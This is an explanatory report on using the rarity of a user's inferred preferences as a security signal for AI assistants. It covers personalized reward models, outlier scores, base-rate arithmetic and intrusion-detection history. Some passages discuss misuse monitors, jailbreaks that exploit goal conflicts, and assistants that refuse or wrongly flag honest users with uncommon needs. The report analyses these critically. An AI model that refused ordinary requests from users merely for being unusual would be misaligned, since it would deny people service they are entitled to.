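# Treating Users with Rare Preferences as a Security Risk: What It Catches and What It Costs Minority Users

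## What does it mean to treat an unusual user as a risk?

Online platforms and AI assistants record signs of what their users want, such as purchases, votes, conversations and ratings of answers. A service that holds these records for many people can measure how much each user differs from the rest, and some researchers have suggested using that difference to look for people who mean harm. A detector based on this difference will also flag some honest users whose tastes, needs or backgrounds are uncommon.

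Services look at the user because the text of a request often doesn't make its purpose clear. A notary preparing for a signing and someone planning to impersonate a stranger might both ask an assistant, "What documents are needed to verify someone's identity?" In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) assembled 45 such questions, each with a harmless and a harmful motive. In another pair, an IT specialist and a hacker both ask how companies keep intruders out of their networks. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the pairs, and the researchers kept only those on which at least five of six human annotators agreed about the motives.

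A filter that reads only the question must treat two people who ask the same question alike. To tell them apart, it needs more information, such as a stated purpose, earlier messages, the account's history, or a comparison with other users, which is the only one of these that depends on how unusual the user is.

Zheng and colleagues would rather write better refusals than try to detect intent. They asked 480 people to imagine having either a benign or a malicious motive and to rate an assistant's responses. The ratings depended heavily on the kind of response and hardly at all on the motive. General information without usable detail cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But the ratings only measure how users feel, and participants also liked full compliance best when their assigned motive was malicious, which is not a good reason to comply. The experiment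 did not measure how much harm better refusals or intent detection would prevent, so it does not refute the case for knowing more about the user.

### Profiles, outliers and flags

A *preference profile* is a summary, usually a list of numbers, of what a system infers a user likes or wants. An *outlier* is a user whose profile or behaviour is far from that of most users, and an *outlier score* is a number that measures that distance. A *flag* is a mark a system puts on a user who may be a risk, before it imposes any penalty. A *malicious user* uses a service to harm others or manipulate its results. An *honest user* has legitimate aims, even if they look odd to others.

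"Outlier" describes a position in the data and "malicious" describes conduct. To flag outliers is to take the position as evidence of the conduct.

It is normal to be unusual in some respect. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on personalized AI with invented users who either like or dislike each of 13 features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. That makes 8,192 possible users. Suppose that 90% of people like each feature, and that liking one has no bearing on liking another. Only about a quarter of people (0.9 to the 13th power, or 0.25) would side with the majority on all 13. Since most people would be in a minority on something, that alone can't identify the unusual users. Somebody has to decide which differences count, how to add them up, and how different a user must be to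 be treated as a risk.

### Three meanings of "minority"

The meaning of "minority" often shifts within arguments about outlier detection. A *statistical minority* is a set of users who are few in the data, for whatever reason. A *societal minority* is a smaller social group, often disadvantaged, defined for example by ethnicity, religion, disability or gender identity. A *minority viewpoint* is an opinion or value that few users of a service hold.

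A user can be rare in the data, belong to a societal minority or hold a minority viewpoint, and each can occur without the others. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) points out that the people whose judgements train AI models are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated. A Bengali speaker in Dhaka may therefore be rare in the data even though she belongs to the majority at home and thinks much as her neighbours do. A deaf person belongs to a societal minority but is a typical user of a forum for deaf people. A retired banker who wants to abolish income tax holds a minority viewpoint, but that does not make him disadvantaged.

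Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Personalisation within bounds* when they list how personalized language models could benefit people. One benefit is meeting the communication needs of marginalised communities, including disabled people and speakers of neglected dialects. They list representing values that current models overlook as a separate benefit.

An outlier detector detects only what is rare in the data. Whether it flags societal minorities depends on whether group membership shows in people's choices, and it often does. Gârbacea warns that a system can infer political views, health conditions and sexual orientation from preferences that look innocuous. A service that never asks about these traits could still flag people for preferences that correlate with them.

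### The proposals so far

*Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that fills a community's social media feed according to the taste of chosen members, called curators. Because curators cannot read everything, a model uses other members' votes to predict whether each curator would upvote a post. The post reaches the main feed if the model predicts that a large enough share of curators would upvote it. On voting data from Reddit, the model predicted curators' votes correctly 82% of the time, compared with 66% for following the majority.

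Such a system is open to manipulation. He and colleagues expect little damage from a few people who upvote junk, since the model would learn that their votes do not correlate with the curators' and would stop giving them weight. They worry more about someone who poses as a respected member, becomes a curator and then votes to serve other goals. They suggest that future systems could look for inconsistencies in a person's voting and for "significant discrepancies from other users' voting histories". They make this proposal in one sentence about future research. They did not build such a detector, and they had not yet run Cura itself in a live community.

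The two signals in that sentence are quite different. A curator whose votes change abruptly after her appointment has departed from her own record, regardless of what others like, but one who votes differently from everyone else may be doing what the community chose her to do. He et al. want communities to be able to reserve curator seats for minority voices, and they mention members selected for their unique perspective. A detector that compared curators with other users would tend to flag these people.

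Their own results also suggest that unusual voters can be good for a community. In a sample from r/teenagers, a large Reddit forum, 5.6% of posts broke at least one common norm, such as those against slurs and personal attacks. When the model selected posts by the predicted taste of members who also upvote in r/LesbianActually, 2.5% did. When it counted every member with at least five votes, 3.5% did, though the difference between these two selections could be chance. The r/LesbianActually voters' ranking also matched Reddit's ordinary ranking less closely (a correlation of 0.59) than the all-member ranking did (0.66). These results come from one forum with no planted attackers, so they cannot show how a detector would perform.

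The survey *User Modeling in the Era of Large Language Models* (Tan and Jiang, 2023) puts the idea in more general terms, naming personalization and "suspiciousness detection" as the things that models of users make possible. Both draw on what people write and on whom and what they follow, rate or share. But suspiciousness detection doesn't have to measure how unusual a user is. One of the survey's examples is a study that used the language model GPT-3 to find hate speech by looking for abusive language.

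Nobody appears to have published a working system for AI assistants in 2025 or 2026 that scores how rare a user's preferences are and treats the score as a sign of danger. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) comes closest, suggesting that a model could refuse when it cannot reduce its uncertainty about what a user prefers. This remained a suggestion, and uncertainty differs from rarity because a model is also uncertain about a new user with average preferences.

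More recent work on misuse makes different comparisons. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for reworded versions of a refused request and for sudden changes of subject within a session, which means comparing a user's requests with her own earlier ones. *TraceAegis* (2025) looks for anomalies in the behaviour of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with software tools, and does not consider users' tastes. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a monitor that reads a language model's internal activity during a conversation. They trained it on examples labelled for harmful requests and harmful help, so by design it should not flag an eccentric user who makes an innocent request. AI companies also monitor accounts, and their private systems may go further than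 anything published.

A detector that flags an assistant's users for rare preferences would also need a usable profile of each user. On two real datasets, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) found that adding terms for individual users did not reliably improve predictions of their choices.

### The user to stop and the user to serve

Kirk and colleagues give the most concrete example of the security motive. They warn that, without safeguards, someone could adapt a personalized assistant to mass-produce misogynistic comments for social media or to argue against women's rights on their behalf. An assistant that learns from feedback could treat a user's liking for abuse as just another preference to satisfy. Because such a preference is harmful and presumably uncommon, it is tempting to search for it among users with uncommon preferences.

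Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of limits on what the assistant produces, and do not recommend treating unusual users as a risk. The model provider blocks material that is very likely illegal, such as terrorist content and threats of violence. The provider, or a company that builds an application on the model, may then add its own rules. Users can adjust whatever is left but cannot override the tiers above them. Under this system, the assistant refuses a request for bomb-making instructions because of its content, and nobody needs to know how unusual the user's other preferences are. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a paper on personalized reward models, similarly suggests a shared safety model that filters unsafe outputs. Scoring users by how rare their preferences are would also be a form of profiling, which Kirk and colleagues list among the dangers of personalization because it sorts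 people into categories without their consent.

Barreto and colleagues focus instead on how assistants can fail people whose preferences differ from the majority's. Developers commonly train assistants by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that score well. The usual reward model does not distinguish between users. Suppose 51% of people prefer answer A to a question and 49% prefer answer B. An assistant that always gives A fails 49% of its users every time, while one that picks at random in those proportions fails everybody about half the time.

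Knowing who is asking removes the dilemma. Let z be the probability that a given user prefers A, and let E denote the average over users. An assistant that chooses before it knows the user can satisfy people at a rate of at most max(E[z], 1 − E[z]). If it chooses afterwards, the best rate is E[max(z, 1 − z)], which is never lower. When users are split 51 to 49 and each always prefers the same option, knowing the user raises the best rate from 51% to 100%.

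Barreto and colleagues built a reward model that adapts to a new person after she has ranked about 30 pairs of answers, even if nobody in the training data shared her preferences. They tested it on 500 new users, all of them the invented ones with 13 likes and dislikes. The ordinary model grew less accurate as tastes became more varied, while theirs lost little accuracy once it had learned enough features. The gain for real people is less certain because the test users were invented. Gârbacea argues more broadly for such systems and would combine them with fixed limits. The assistant would adapt its tone, format and level of expertise to the person, while factual accuracy and the protection of third parties would stay the same for everyone.

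If an assistant finds a user far from the average, Barreto and colleagues' reasoning implies that the standard model probably serves that person badly, while someone hunting for outliers would treat the same person as a suspect. Each could be right about different users, and distance from the average alone cannot show which. That distance is useful only if it adds to what the service already knows from the request and the user's conduct. Limits on outputs can stop the bulk misogyny without it. For requests like the one about identity documents, where a notary and an identity thief would use the same words, it helps only if thieves have more unusual profiles than notaries do. That is far from obvious, since notaries are themselves rare among users and a thief can have ordinary tastes.

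### Counting a detector's mistakes

To judge any such detector, we have to count the people it flags and the people it misses. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 1,000 users, 50 of them malicious, and flags everyone whose outlier score passes some threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest users | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All users | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

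*Recall* is the share of malicious users the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of honest users it flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged users who are malicious, 40 of 135, or about 30%. A company could truthfully advertise that its detector flags four in five malicious users and only one in ten honest users, even though about seven in ten of the users it flags are honest.

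Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so either number means little alone. Alfano and colleagues report both for their cyber-misuse monitor. They set it to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in their calibration data, and at that setting it caught 93.1% of the harmful segments in the test data. A rival monitor that read the text caught 72.7%. These figures aren't enough to calculate precision, which also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are malicious (5% of users in the table). They also count pieces of conversation, while the table counts people. A monitor has many more chances to be wrong about someone who uses a service all day.

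An overall false positive rate can also hide which users are wrongly flagged. Suppose that 100 of the 950 honest users write in a dialect that is rare on the service, and that they receive 57 of the 95 mistaken flags. Their false positive rate is 57%, compared with about 4.5% for the other 850 honest users and 10% overall.

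## How does a system infer a user's preferences and measure how rare they are?

To measure how rare a user's preferences are, a system first estimates them from the limited data it has about her, then compares that estimate with its estimates for other users. If the estimate for a new user is wrong, the measure of rarity will be wrong too.

### From choices to a profile

Most of these systems learn from choices between pairs of answers, as RLHF does. The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the *Bradley–Terry–Luce model*. It gives every answer a score r, known as its reward, and predicts that a person will choose A over B with probability

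P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A reward that is higher by 1 gives 73%, and one that is higher by 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 100 and 50 lead to the same prediction as 50 and 0. To train the model, developers adjust the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Ordinary RLHF fits one set of rewards for all users, even where they disagree. In 2024, *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* introduced variational preference learning (VPL), which adds a second input to the reward, a list of numbers z that represents the user, so that r(A) becomes r(A, z). In this report's terms, z is a preference profile.

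VPL builds the profile from a handful of the user's choices between pairs of answers. A language model converts each pair into numbers, and a small network, the encoder, combines the pairs to produce a mean and a variance for each coordinate of z. These define a bell-shaped distribution over the values of z that might describe the user. A wider distribution means the system is less certain about her. To predict how she would rate a new answer, the system draws a z from this distribution and feeds it to the reward model with the answer.

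Training pursues two goals at once. The profile should make the user's recorded choices probable, and it should stay close to a common starting point, the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. The system maximizes

(average log-probability of the choices) − β × (divergence from the standard normal)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps a few choices from moving a profile very far. It matters a good deal for outlier detection, because it pulls people about whom the system knows little toward the middle.

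VPL's inventors tested the method on simulated users, using UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI answers with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One type of user always preferred the more helpful answer, and the other the more honest one. They removed every pair of answers on which the two types agreed. On the remaining pairs, VPL predicted 74.75% of choices correctly, compared with 49.84% for a single shared reward model.

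The two types of user in this test were equally common and disagreed about every pair, so no shared model could have done better than chance. The test does show that VPL can tell two opposed types apart, but it is much weaker evidence that VPL can place a real person among thousands of others. With four simulated types, VPL's lead shrank to 61.49% against the shared model's 53.48%. The researchers had to simulate their users because, they said, realistic preference data from diverse people did not yet exist at scale.

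### Profiles that carry no information

Later work found that VPL often fails to learn a profile at all. When Kim and Kim (2026) retrained it on newer base models in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the encoder gave every user nearly the same output, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which is the starting point.

Researchers tested whether the model had collapsed by inventing an opposite for each user, someone who had made the reverse choice in every pair. The opposite user's mean flips sign in a healthy model but doesn't change in a collapsed one.

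Kim and Kim suggest two causes. Choices between long texts are noisy and hard to compress into a few numbers, and a strong reward model can predict most choices from the answers alone, so training does little to make it use the profile. Results on their toy pet data fit the second explanation. The two types of user in that data disagree only about dogs and cats, and VPL predicted 99.67% of choices with a base model of 3 billion parameters but only 75.33% with one of 8 billion.

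On Kim and Kim's version of the UltraFeedback test, VPL lost its advantage over the shared model. With the smaller base model and two types of user, VPL scored 62.37% and the shared model 62.25%. With four types, they scored 57.03% and 57.07%. The shared model did better than chance this time, so the mix of pairs evidently differed from the 2024 test. Kim and Kim's repair, which trains the encoder to give opposite users mirror-image profiles, raised VPL's four-type score to 61.56%.

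In the two-type run, about 88% of the profiles' coordinates varied from user to user, so the profiles had not collapsed, but they hardly improved the predictions. A service that computed outlier scores from profiles like these would find many outliers, whereas collapsed profiles would produce none. It might then be singling people out for differences that have little to do with what they like.

Results on real people are no better. *One Adapts to Any* compared methods on 1,287 participants in PRISM, a dataset in which people talked with language models and marked the answers they preferred. VPL correctly predicted 64.3% of choices, a shared model 64.4%, and the best method, the paper's own, 65.3%. For the tenth of users it predicted worst, a version of that method got only about 38% right, which is below chance. Some of this is selection, since each participant had only about three test conversations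 and bad luck alone would put some people in the bottom tenth. But the paper also attributes the errors to unique or inconsistent feedback. If that is right, the people with the rarest preferences tend to have the least reliable profiles.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, also found that VPL scored lower than a shared model on all three benchmarks, for example 59.2% against 60.1% on PRISM. However, they criticize other methods for overconfidence, because those methods represent each user as a single point with no measure of uncertainty. Such methods treat an estimate based on three recorded choices as if it were as reliable as one based on nineteen.

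Their alternative gives each choice its own mean and variance and adds up the precisions:

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σₙ²

Here σ² is the variance of the user's profile in one coordinate, and each σᵢ² is the variance attached to one choice. Each further choice reduces the profile's variance, and clear choices reduce it more than ambiguous ones. On PRISM this method reached 61.8% and cut the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.084 with the shared model to 0.027. But an outlier score depends on the user's estimated position, and good predictions of choices do not guarantee that the stated uncertainty about that position is right.

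Researchers now have more real data than they did when VPL was developed. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents choices by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a median of 67 comparisons each. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026) collected 44,226 choices from 8,167 players of interactive stories, about five per player. These datasets are large for preference research but small for studying rarity. A type of user who makes up one in a thousand would contribute about four people to the first dataset and eight to the second, who would have made about forty choices in total.

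### From a profile to an outlier score

Suppose that the profiles are good. The simplest outlier score is the distance from the average user, but raw distance misleads when people vary more in some preferences than in others. The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this by measuring distance in units of the population's own spread:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the user's profile, m is the average profile, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates move together. If the coordinates are unrelated, the formula amounts to dividing each coordinate's difference from the average by that coordinate's standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up.

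A simple profile might have two coordinates, one for how much detail a user likes and one for how much formality. If both follow a standard normal distribution and are independent, the share of users whose squared distance from the average exceeds t is exp(−t/2). A user at (3, 1) wants far more detail than most people and somewhat more formality. Her squared distance is 3² + 1² = 10, so about 0.67% of users are farther from the average than she is.

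So on a service with a million ordinary users, about 6,700 would be further from the average than she is. They include people who want hardly any detail and people who strongly dislike formality, because the score ignores direction. All of them are honest by assumption, so this figure does not measure how many malicious users would be at the same distance.

How rare a squared distance of 10 is depends on the number of coordinates, because the average squared distance in a standard normal population equals that number. With 13 unrelated preferences instead of two, about 69% of users would exceed 10. A service that keeps adding coordinates to its profiles without raising its threshold will eventually flag most of its users.

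Squared distance also depends on the correlation between preferences. Consider users at (2, 2) and (2, −2). If detail and formality are uncorrelated, both have a squared distance of 8, which 1.8% of users exceed. If the correlation is 0.8, people who like detail usually like formality too, and the squared distance of the user at (2, 2) falls to 4.4, which about 11% of users exceed. The user at (2, −2) wants a great deal of detail in casual language. Neither preference is remarkable alone, but the combination is so rare that her squared distance rises to 40, which about two in a billion users exceed.

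That last figure would not hold in any real population, because it assumes the bell curve holds far out in the tails, where real data usually contain many more people than the curve predicts. Real users may also form several clusters. If a service has two groups of users, one centred on −3 and the other on +3 along some preference, a user at 0 is exactly average, but almost no other users are near 0.

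The *local outlier factor* handles clusters by comparing each user with her neighbours instead of with the average. The system finds her k nearest neighbours, with k often around 20, and estimates how densely users are packed around her and around each neighbour. Her score is the neighbours' average density divided by her own. A score near 1 means her surroundings are about as crowded as theirs, and a score well above 1 means she is more isolated than they are. The user between the two camps would get a high score. A member of a close-knit group far from everyone else would get a score near 1, provided the group is larger than k. If the group has ten members and k is 20, 11 of her neighbours come from outside it, and she can look isolated.

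*Isolation forests* dispense with both averages and densities. The system takes a random sample of users, picks a coordinate at random and splits the sample at a random value between the lowest and the highest. It keeps splitting each part in the same way until every user is alone or the splitting reaches a preset limit. Someone far from the rest tends to end up alone after a few cuts, while someone in a crowd needs many. The system repeats this with many samples and averages the number of cuts, h, for each user. The usual score is

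s = 2^(−h / c)

where c is the number of cuts one would expect for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 users. A user who needs 10.2 cuts on average scores 0.5, and one who needs only five scores about 0.71.

The methods can disagree about the same person. The user between the camps looks ordinary by Mahalanobis distance but isolated by the local outlier factor, while members of a distant but close-knit group can look isolated by Mahalanobis distance and ordinary by the local outlier factor. The mathematics alone can't determine which of them is the outlier, because that depends on why the service is looking for outliers.

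### Rare or merely unknown

All three scores are calculated as if the profile were accurate. When a user has made only a few choices, her score may depend more on how the system estimated her profile than on her preferences.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong et al., 2025) describes each user as a weighted mixture of shared reward functions, one of which might favour brevity and another formality. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. For a new user, the system keeps the functions fixed and looks for the weights that best explain her choices. The formula doesn't pull those weights toward the average user's, so after a single choice, the best-fitting mixture puts all its weight on whichever function most favours the answer she picked over the one she rejected. This places her at an extreme corner of the space, whereas VPL's penalty would have left her near the centre after the same choice.

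A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose users' true positions on one preference follow a standard normal distribution, so only 0.27% of users are more than 3 standard deviations from the average in either direction. Each choice measures the user's position with random error of variance 4. After n choices, one system uses the average of the measurements as its estimate. Another multiplies that average by n/(n + 4) to account for how rare extreme users are.

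| Choices seen | Share of all users whose plain average lies beyond 3 | Adjusted estimate for a user whose plain average is 3 | Chance that this user's true position lies beyond 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.6 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 1.5 | 1.7% |
| 36 | 0.44% | 2.7 | 17% |

A service that used plain averages and flagged everyone beyond 3 would flag 18% of its users after their first choice, nearly all of them because of noise. With the adjusted estimate, a user would need a reading of 15 on their first choice to appear beyond 3. Unusual newcomers would therefore look average for a long time, as would a malicious user who kept opening new accounts. Lee and colleagues' method pulls profiles toward several learned types of taste instead of one centre, so a newcomer would resemble one of those types.

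The last column of the table is a better basis for a decision because it combines the estimate with its uncertainty. Even after 36 choices, a user whose average reading is 3 has only a 17% chance of having a true value beyond 3, because many more people are just inside that line than outside it, and some of their readings overshoot.

Rarity and uncertainty need separate measures. A user with hundreds of consistent but peculiar choices is rare, and the system can be sure of it. The system can be unsure about newcomers, but it can also stay unsure about people with broad tastes even after many choices. Lee and colleagues show a PRISM participant whose ten choices were spread over five styles and whose uncertainty was 0.56. Another participant, with only three choices, all of the same kind, had an uncertainty of 0.75.

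The VPL paper suggests that a model could refuse when it remains uncertain about a user's preferences, as a defense against *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model to break its rules) that exploit conflicts between the model's goals. Such a refusal does not imply that the user is malicious. It would affect newcomers and people with broad tastes, but it would not stop a malicious user whose preferences were clear.

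They also note that a personalized model could end up serving adversarial users, and that a distribution over users might help to identify rare behaviour. They consider having the model respond to such behaviour by switching from the user's own preferences to more widely shared values. For an honest user, that would be a much milder mistake than a refusal, since she would still get an answer, only a less personal one.

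An easier way to reduce uncertainty about a user's preferences is to ask her questions. VPL can select the questions whose answers would narrow her profile most, and in simulated robot tasks this achieved the same performance with half as many questions. Questions that everyone answers the same way don't help. If a user's preferences are rare, more answers only make the system more certain that they are.

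### Users who disagree with the majority

A system can also measure how rare a user's preferences are without a profile. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) count how often a user picks the same answer as the majority when comparing two answers. If the choices match less than half the time, they call her a *minority user*.

This definition and distance from the average can classify the same user differently. Suppose that most people mildly prefer detailed answers and one user insists on them. If the detailed answer's reward is higher by 1 for most people and by 5 for her, the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula predicts that they choose it 73% of the time and she chooses it 99% of the time. Her profile is far from the average, yet she nearly always agrees with the majority. Someone who slightly prefers short answers may be closer to the average but disagree with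 the majority more than half the time.

Dong and colleagues applied their definition to three datasets. Only one has real people, five annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts. The majority vote predicted each annotator's choices between 81% and 87% of the time, so none of them was a minority user. In P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset built around opposing preferences, the range was 51% to 59%. Its users disagreed about almost every pair, so a label that depends on which side of 50% a user falls would mean little. The third dataset, Personal-LLM, uses eight existing reward models as stand-ins for people. One of the eight was a minority user, with a figure of 33%.

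For this one simulated user, a reward model shared by everyone failed to capture its preferences, while a separate model for each user preserved them. A method that learns jointly from all users but gives each one a profile succeeded only partly. Dong and colleagues rate VPL as able to adapt to new users but do not rate it as fair to minority ones. This pattern is plausible because pooling data helps most where users are alike, but it rests on a single artificial case. The separate models also had much more data than real services have for each user. Personal-LLM contains 333,000 samples for its eight users, whereas the median participant in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* made 67 comparisons.

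Training on individual preferences also made a reward model worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a model that its developers had already trained to judge both, and trained it further on individual users' choices. Its safety and reasoning scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks good answers above bad ones, fell by up to 20%. The scores barely changed after training on the Reddit summaries, where people mostly agreed, but dropped substantially after training on the two synthetic datasets.

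The P-SOUPS results suggest that a drop in safety after an assistant adapts to an unusual user is not evidence that the user wanted anything unsafe. Users in P-SOUPS differ only in the expertise, amount of information and style they want, yet training on these harmless preferences made the model worse at recognizing safe answers.

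## How likely is a user with a rare profile to be malicious?

Even when a service has correctly identified a user's preferences as rare, it can't estimate how likely she is to be malicious without knowing how common malicious users are and how much more often they have rare profiles than honest users do. People tend to forget how few users are malicious. For AI assistants, nobody seems to have measured how often malicious users have rare profiles.

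### From a flag to a probability

Let M stand for a malicious user, H for an honest one and F for a flag. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged user is malicious is

P(M | F) = P(F | M) × P(M) / P(F)

The chance that she is honest is the same expression with H in place of M. Dividing one by the other removes P(F):

P(M | F) / P(H | F) = (P(M) / P(H)) × (P(F | M) / P(F | H))

After a user is flagged, the odds that they are malicious equal the odds before the flag times the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as often the flag appears among malicious users as among honest ones. This ratio equals recall divided by the false positive rate.

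Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 0.1% are malicious. Its detector flags 80% of the malicious users and 1% of the honest ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 80.

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 800 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,790 |

Suppose one user in a thousand is malicious, and the system flags 80% of malicious users and 1% of honest ones. A flag then raises the odds that a user is malicious from 1:999 to 80:999, a probability of 7.4%. The flagged user is 74 times as likely to be malicious as before, but is still probably honest. Concluding from the 80% and 1% alone that the user is probably malicious, without considering how few users are malicious, is the *base-rate fallacy*.

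Catching more malicious users would barely improve precision, which would rise to only 9.1% even with perfect recall. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to about 44%.

Now suppose that 5% of the honest users belong to a minority whose members the detector flags at a rate of 5%. These 49,950 people receive about 2,500 mistaken flags, a quarter of the total. (For the overall rate to stay at 1%, the detector must flag other honest users at about 0.8%.)

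A flag is also weaker evidence against minority users. If malicious users are as common in the minority as elsewhere, and the detector catches 80% of them in both groups, the likelihood ratio is 16 for the minority and about 101 for everyone else. A flagged minority user then has a 1.6% chance of being malicious, compared with 9.2% for other flagged users. A service that applied the average of 7.4% to everybody would overstate a flagged minority user's chance of being malicious more than fourfold.

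### Adding evidence of conduct

Suppose the service also tracks which users keep rewording requests it has refused. If 40% of malicious users and 2% of honest users do this, the likelihood ratio is 20. The odds that a user with both signs is malicious are then 1,600 to 999, or a probability of about 62%. Both signs appear in 320 malicious users and about 200 honest ones. Requiring both signs lowers recall, because the service then misses 680 of its 1,000 malicious users.

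Multiplying the ratios is only valid if the signs are independent among malicious users and also among honest users. This may well not hold here, because an assistant that misunderstands people with uncommon needs will wrongly refuse them more often, and they will reword their requests. If 10% of the flagged honest users do so, instead of 2%, about 1,000 of them will show both signs, and precision will be 24%. The correct multiplier is the likelihood ratio of the second sign among users who already have the first, which is 4 here. If the second sign added no information to the first, the multiplier would be 1 and precision would stay at 7.4%. Dependence can also make precision higher than independence would, if honest users with rare profiles are especially unlikely to show the second sign.

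When the detector flags a user twice, a week apart, the probability of malice is lower than the roughly 86% that two independent flags would give. People's tastes change little in a week, so the detector will flag most of the same honest users again.

### Axelsson on intrusion detection

Computer security researchers have known about this problem for 25 years. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied Bayes' rule to intrusion detection software. In its example, a small office's computers write a million log records a day, and 20 of them come from intrusions (two intrusions, ten records each). If a detector caught every intrusion but also flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless records, about 2% of its alarms would be genuine. For two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine, its false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

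The best published results he could find for anomaly detectors, which treat whatever is unusual as suspect, had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that searched for known attacks came close to his target. His evidence on anomaly detection was thin because it came from a single 1993 study. He also noted that someone using a stolen account might leave many more than ten records, which would make detection easier.

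Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, returned to the problem using the example of a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.37% of packets, a typical rate for published detectors, it would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check 12 an hour, the network would need almost 37,000 analysts per shift. Counting packets exaggerates the workload because one event produces many packets, and Erbacher accepts that the problem is smaller when whole sessions are counted. He also found that false alarm rates had fallen at most tenfold in nearly twenty years, while traffic had grown more than tenfold.

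Field records support this. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), examined 115 million alerts from four years at an American supercomputing centre. About one in 10,000 was connected with a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attempts, where the intent was still malicious. The alerts also could not reveal four of the 11 successful attacks the team investigated. The system consisted mostly of rules written by the centre's staff, so the result tests Axelsson's arithmetic more than it tests outlier detection.

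*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies the argument to users instead of log records. Because so few users are hackers, it proposes rules for how long to wait before responding to a signal. Waiting helps if the user does something informative in the meantime, but checking the same rare profile again would add little.

### Unusual activity and attacks

A lower false alarm rate would solve Axelsson's problem, but Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, raised one that better measurement cannot remove. They asked why network operators rarely used the anomaly detectors that did well in research. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its training examples than at finding attacks unlike them. A detector trained only on normal activity has to treat everything else as hostile, and real networks constantly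 produce new, harmless activity. They called the other part a "semantic gap". A detector can show that activity is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack.

At the supercomputing centre, 49% of alerts were what Yang and colleagues call benign triggers, meaning that the system correctly detected what its rules described but the event had a legitimate explanation. An alert about an honest user with a rare profile is also a benign trigger. Security analysts interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) commonly thought that most of their false alarms were of this kind.

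Later research has mostly supported Sommer and Paxson's doubts about laboratory results. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, repeated experiments that had reported near-perfect scores on public datasets. Many of these experiments had split the data at random, so traffic from one attack could appear in both the training and the test data. When Campos kept all traffic from each attack in only one of the two sets, performance fell, and models trained on one dataset performed poorly even on closely related ones. These models learned from labelled attacks, which should be easier than judging by rarity alone. Campos warns that methods without labels are prone to false alarms from rare but harmless behaviour.

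### The search for terrorists

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some officials hoped to find terrorists by searching records of ordinary people's purchases, travel and calls. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argued that this would fail. They compared it to screening 300 million people for a disease that affects one in a thousand, which makes the disease far more common than terrorists are. A test that detects 99% of cases and gives a false positive for 1% of healthy people would find 297,000 patients, but it would also send almost three million healthy people for a biopsy.

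Jonas and Harper wrote that companies can find credit card fraud because they have many thousands of known cases a year to learn from, while terrorist attacks are too few and too different from one another to provide a pattern. They rejected the alternative of investigating everyone who is unusual, partly because everyone is an outlier in some sense. They also wrote that this could be worse than a random search, since terrorists could act as normally as possible. That would be true only if terrorists were less likely than other people to look unusual (a likelihood ratio below 1), and Jonas and Harper had no data showing this.

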